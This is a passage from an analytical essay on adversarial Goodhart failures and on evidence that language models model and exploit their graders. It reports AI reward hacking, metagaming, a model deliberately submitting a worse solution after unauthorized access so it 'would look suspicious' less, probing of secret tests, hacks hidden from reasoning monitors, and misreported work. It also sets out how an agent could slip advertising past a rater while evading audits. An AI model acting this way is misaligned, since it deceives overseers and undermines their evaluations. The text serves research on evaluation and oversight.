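| Long, recommends the rival's | −1 | +1 | −1 | No | |
| Short, recommends the rival's | −1 | −1 | +1 | Yes | No |

Across all four answers, the product is uncorrelated with the agent's goal, because both average zero and so does A multiplied by the product: (1 − 1 − 1 × −1 − 1) / 4 = 0. The two answers that the agent submits also look balanced, since each recommends a different company. But the rater discards the short one, and the remaining answer recommends the agent's product. Without the agent's interference, the rater would have kept both long answers, one for each company.

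The agent could have got the same result more crudely by submitting only answers that recommend its product. Selecting on A × X instead helps it avoid detection, because an auditor who counted recommendations among the submitted answers would find nothing wrong. The audit therefore has to look at what the rater kept.

To make this work, the agent must know that somebody will select after it does, and which way the error points. If the rater actually preferred short answers, the same two submissions would leave only the rival's recommendation. When the agent is right about the direction with probability p, the average value of A among the kept answers is

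p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This is zero for an agent that guesses at random and 0.6 for one that is right 80% of the time. The agent doesn't need to know what the rater really wants or why the rater likes length.

Feedback can replace some of this knowledge. Suppose a policy earns a reward whenever the rater keeps an answer that recommends the product. Trial and error would reinforce long recommendations of the product, even if the policy had no model of the rater. But it would not reinforce the short recommendations of the rival, which earn nothing. The policy could therefore learn to get advertising past the rater without modeling the rater, but to look balanced it would need either such a model or a separate reward for looking balanced.

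### Is the adversarial class too broad?

Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of adversarial Goodhart covers any agent with a different goal, while Gao and colleagues' requires active manipulation of the proxy. Gao and colleagues warn that their scaling laws may break down once models are capable of such manipulation.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial class, defined this way, is too broad to be very useful. It adds that this class is defined by who acts, whereas the regressional and extremal classes are defined by statistics, which makes it hard to show that the classes don't overlap or that they cover everything. The post eventually accepts the class but proposes dividing it, for example by separating rewards whose best possible outcome is wrong from rewards that mislead along the way. In its example of the latter, a simulated agent was supposed to cross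 a room but learned to walk out of bounds, because ending the episode at zero was better than collecting penalties while it searched for the goal.

Manheim concedes some of this in a reply, noting that the 2018 paper had called adversarial Goodhart less clear than the other classes. In later work, Manheim argues that every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. On this view, "adversarial" describes a cause, not a fourth mechanism. The four-answer example supports this, because the rater selects for error, as in any regressional failure, and the agent has only arranged that selecting for error also selects for its advertising.

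It is harder to say whether the class includes misleading outputs that training finds by itself. The best argument for including them comes from Manheim and Garrabrant's model of an incentive, in which an agent's new goal is its old goal plus the evaluator's measure. Reinforcement learning changes a policy in a similar way, so that it produces outputs that score well, sometimes at the expense of the truth. A rater who has approved a wrong answer also has little reason to care whether the policy knew it was wrong.

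The counterargument is that this model starts with an agent that already has goals and responds to the incentive. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the developers chose the reward and ran the training, so the intervention came from the evaluator's side, which makes the failure causal Goodhart by the 2018 definition. If every trained habit counted as an agent's goal, almost no failure in reinforcement learning would count as causal.

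The second argument seems stronger, because the two labels lead to different predictions. A policy with a padding habit will keep padding after the rater stops rewarding it, whereas an agent that is trying to influence the rater will look for another way to do so. It makes sense to treat misleading outputs as causal until there is evidence that they depend on what the policy believes about its evaluator. But training can also teach a policy to model its evaluator, so showing that a behavior came from training doesn't establish which label applies.

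### Writers who know the pass mark

Strategic classification is the study of what happens when people know the rule that will be used to judge them and can spend effort or money to change the features it uses. It helps explain how adversarial and causal failures are related.

Suppose a rater passes answers with a grade of at least 10, and writers will work up to four hours to pass. Padding an answer takes one hour per point, and improving it takes three. A writer whose answer would have earned 7 can pass by padding for three hours or improving it for nine, so only padding is worth the effort. Every writer who starts at 6 or above will pass.

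A rater who understands this could raise the pass mark to 14. A writer who starts at 10 can then just reach it by padding, and nobody who starts below 10 can. The rater passes the intended writers again, but good writers who start between 10 and 14 now have to pad, and those who refuse fail.

Making padding less effective works better. If the rater returns the mark to 10 and corrects for length, so that padding takes five hours per point, a writer who starts at 9 will spend three hours improving the answer instead. The writer is just as selfish as before and knows just as much about the rule, but improving the answer is now the fastest way to pass.

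The agent tries to raise the grade because it has a separate goal, but whether the attempt does any damage depends on the causal structure. Knowledge of the evaluator therefore isn't harmful in itself. For example, students who know that an exam covers algebra may learn algebra.

### Developers and raters as agents

We can tell that human developers model the evaluator without inspecting their thoughts, because they read benchmark papers, know how the scoring works and want good results to attract customers. *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům* (2026), an article on the Czech news site iDNES.cz that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, links Google's Gemini 4 Argon with "benchmaxxing", the practice of tuning a model to maximize its scores on standard tests. Some Google employees doubted that the model's test results reflected what it could do, particularly in programming, though others were confident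 in the company's progress. These doubts don't show that Google tuned the model for the tests, since a model can also do well on a test and badly at work because the test covers too little.

Paid raters have goals of their own as well. A rater who earns money per label can save time by pasting each pair of answers into a chatbot and copying its choice. Suppose 40% of raters do this with the same chatbot, and a developer takes the majority vote of three raters. The chance that at least two of the three used the chatbot is

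3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35%

On about a third of the pairs, the chatbot's answer would determine the label whatever the remaining rater thought. The 40% is illustrative, but the effect on quality checks doesn't depend on the exact figure. Raters who copy the same chatbot will agree on nearly every pair, so overall agreement among raters rises. A developer who dismisses raters for disagreeing with the majority may dismiss the honest ones.

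The raters in this example know that their employer checks how often they agree rather than how carefully they rate, and they exploit this. As a result, the developer has a judge model's verdicts labeled as human ones, even if no policy has done anything to cause it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Showing that a language model has an evaluator model is harder, because a habit can produce the same outputs. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues change what the model believes about the grader without rewarding any new behavior. They train it on thousands of invented documents, such as company memos and news articles, that describe the grader's preferences. The documents never show a model acting on those preferences, so the model has no examples of that behavior to imitate.

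Their early attempts ran into a problem. If a model learns that the grader prefers a certain coding style and adopts it, the model may have concluded that users prefer it too. The researchers therefore give the grader and a second party opposite preferences, then train another copy of the model on the reverse. For a coding style f, the measure is

gap = logit(rate of f when the grader prefers it) − logit(rate of f when the other party prefers it)

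where logit(r) is the logarithm of r / (1 − r), which makes changes near 0% and 100% comparable with changes in the middle. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

To test the method, they trained versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, each to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

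They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
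| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version mostly followed the preference the documents attributed to the grader. Its 87% was close to its rate before it had read any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards completion hardly made it worse. The difference between the conditions came mainly from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty.

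On coding style, the average preference for the grader over users, leadership or a fictional EU law also rose during training. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that the late version had just become more responsive to documents of any kind. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests similarly raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

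This is good evidence that the optimizer models the evaluator, but it has limits. The researchers mostly used coding tasks, and they tested versions of o3 that OpenAI never released. The documents may have favored one party in ways that nobody noticed. The results also don't show why the model sides with the grader, so they can't establish that it has a separate goal.

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented documents about the biases of reward models. The model went on to exploit biases that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, apparently by using what it had learned from the documents. Lyu and colleagues' exposure formula can't explain this, because a trick that the policy has never tried has an exposure of zero.

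### What laboratories saw in 2026

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined o3's written reasoning. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that the task doesn't mention. During reinforcement learning, metagaming increased on both safety tests and ordinary engineering tests. The share of safety-test samples in which o3 wrote that it might be in a safety test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no safety tasks.

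Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming, which also occurred in a test where reasoning length stayed roughly constant. In another test, o3 learned that a high score would block its deployment, and its reasoning about being evaluated increased over training. When the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would block deployment, that reasoning didn't increase. The reasoning therefore looks more like a response to incentives than a stock phrase. But o3's harmful actions didn't consistently increase with its metagaming, so reasoning about a grader doesn't always lead to exploiting it.

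Højmark and colleagues also collect reports from other evaluations:

- Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
- In training runs of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.
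- In Claude Fable 5, researchers weakened an internal representation of the grader. The model's behavior changed and its training reward fell.
- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what a task's secret tests contained, according to the evaluation group METR.

The Fable result is the most informative about what models represent, because the researchers changed the representation and saw an effect. The Mythos case is a single incident, but a model that had only learned to chase high scores would not have given up points.

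Other reports could be explained by either a learned habit or a model of the evaluator. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes Anthropic's "Hacker Opus", a version of Claude that Qi and colleagues deliberately trained on flawed tasks. It cheated on benchmarks, but it refused harmful requests as reliably as the normal model unless the prompt announced that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. It may have been working out what the grader would reward, or the visible grader may have triggered a habit it had learned in graded tasks.

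*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* trained a model to cheat on tasks that included no oversight. On other tasks, where cheating required evading oversight, its success rate rose from 23% to 50%. The training examples couldn't have taught it how to evade oversight, which suggests it adapted to the situation. However, the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure.

There is also evidence of misleading behavior without a visible plan. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that models often misreport their work after reasoning only that they should summarize what they did. Across many models, cheating on long tasks correlated with inventing plausible answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a nonexistent software tool, and a general tendency to bluff could explain both.

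Google's evidence shows that reward hacking can become harder to detect from a model's written reasoning. The safety card for Gemini 4 Argon describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which training put pressure on that reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

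If the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. Penalizing certain words is enough to train a model to leave them out, even if it doesn't know that anyone is reading its reasoning. But the rise in silent hacks means we can't rule out an evaluator model just because the reasoning doesn't mention the grader.

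The dispute over *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* is narrower than it first appears. One of the researchers behind the metagaming post replied in the comments that models do adapt to what they think the grader wants, citing the belief experiments. The essay's writer already agreed, and was arguing that the annoying behavior people meet in everyday use is mostly reflex. The same model could easily act on reflex and also adapt to the grader, with its beliefs about the grader mattering most on tasks that resemble its training.

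### How a model that knows its grader behaves differently

An optimizer that models the evaluator can exploit a flaw the first time it encounters one. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, policies without planted tricks produced a worthless answer only about once in 9,200 attempts, so training rarely had one to reinforce. A policy already able to predict which worthless answers the judge would accept could write one immediately.

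An optimizer that models its evaluator can also give different graders different answers. It might pad for a rater who likes length and write briefly for one who doesn't. A learned habit can produce the same behavior if training included both raters and some cue that distinguishes them, as in Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users. An optimizer that models the evaluator could also adapt to a grader it has only read about.

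A model with a separate goal could also behave well on an easy test, where an exploit would gain little and could attract attention, and save the exploit for a test that decides whether it is deployed. There is much less evidence for this. Claude Mythos gave up points to avoid suspicion, but only within a single task.

These differences suggest what to test:

| Test | Trained habit | Evaluator model | Separate goal |
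|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns of a flaw that no reward has reinforced | Usually ignores it | Exploits it | Exploits it if that serves the goal |
| The model learns that the grader's taste has changed, with no new rewards | Continues as before | Adapts immediately | Adapts if approval is still useful |
| The model is convinced that nobody is grading | Continues as before | Has no approval to seek, so it is hard to predict | Pursues its goal directly |
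| An exploit would cost points now and pay off later | Doesn't wait | Has little reason to wait | May wait |

The first two tests are feasible today, using documents like those in the experiments above. The last two require convincing a capable model that it isn't being tested. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognized a stated conflict between users and a grader as a trap. One model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. The researchers therefore change models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt.

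High grades and persuasive wrong answers don't show whether a policy has learned a habit or models the evaluator. Garrabrant's sampling test doesn't show this either, because it separates selection from intervention and doesn't test what the trained policy represents.

### Why secrecy and repairs lose some of their force

Hiding test items is less effective against a model that can infer what a test probably checks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya quote o3's reasoning about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work, and GPT-5.6 Sol searched for hidden tests.

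Secrecy can still help by making the grader's flaw harder to predict. Suppose an honest attempt passes 60% of the time, while a shortcut passes only if the model has correctly guessed the flaw. A model that optimizes only for passing will take the shortcut when it assigns its guess more than a 60% chance of being right. If the developer picks at random from four graders with different flaws, the best guess is right 25% of the time, so honest work is more likely to pass. One commenter on *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* suggests that complicated graders and realistic tasks already have this effect, because serving the user becomes the easiest way to score well. But if all four graders favor long answers, the model can exploit that flaw without identifying the grader.

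Models also guess wrong about what an evaluator rewards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that a model may correctly recognize a safety test but wrongly conclude that it should follow every instruction, when the test rewards refusal. An inaccurate model of the evaluator can therefore lead to behavior that neither the grader rewards nor the developer wants.

Fixing a flaw in a judge works well against a policy that exploits the flaw only out of habit. If a policy has learned to add headings and the judge stops rewarding them, the policy gains nothing until training happens to find another trick. But a model that knows several of the judge's weaknesses can switch to another one immediately. Publishing the fix may even help such a model, because future models will probably train on papers about the biases of judges and reward models, and these papers resemble the documents that Højmark et al. and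 Marks et al. used to teach models about graders.

Højmark and colleagues warn that training against the bad behavior may only teach the model what graders reward in that setting, leaving its tendency to follow graders intact. In o3, metagaming on an impossible coding task fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% between the end of this reinforcement learning and the released model. But on a test that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and harmful actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

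The second result could be a real improvement, or the model could have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still trying to determine which. They are using models' written reasoning to check other ways of detecting metagaming while that reasoning is still legible enough to study.
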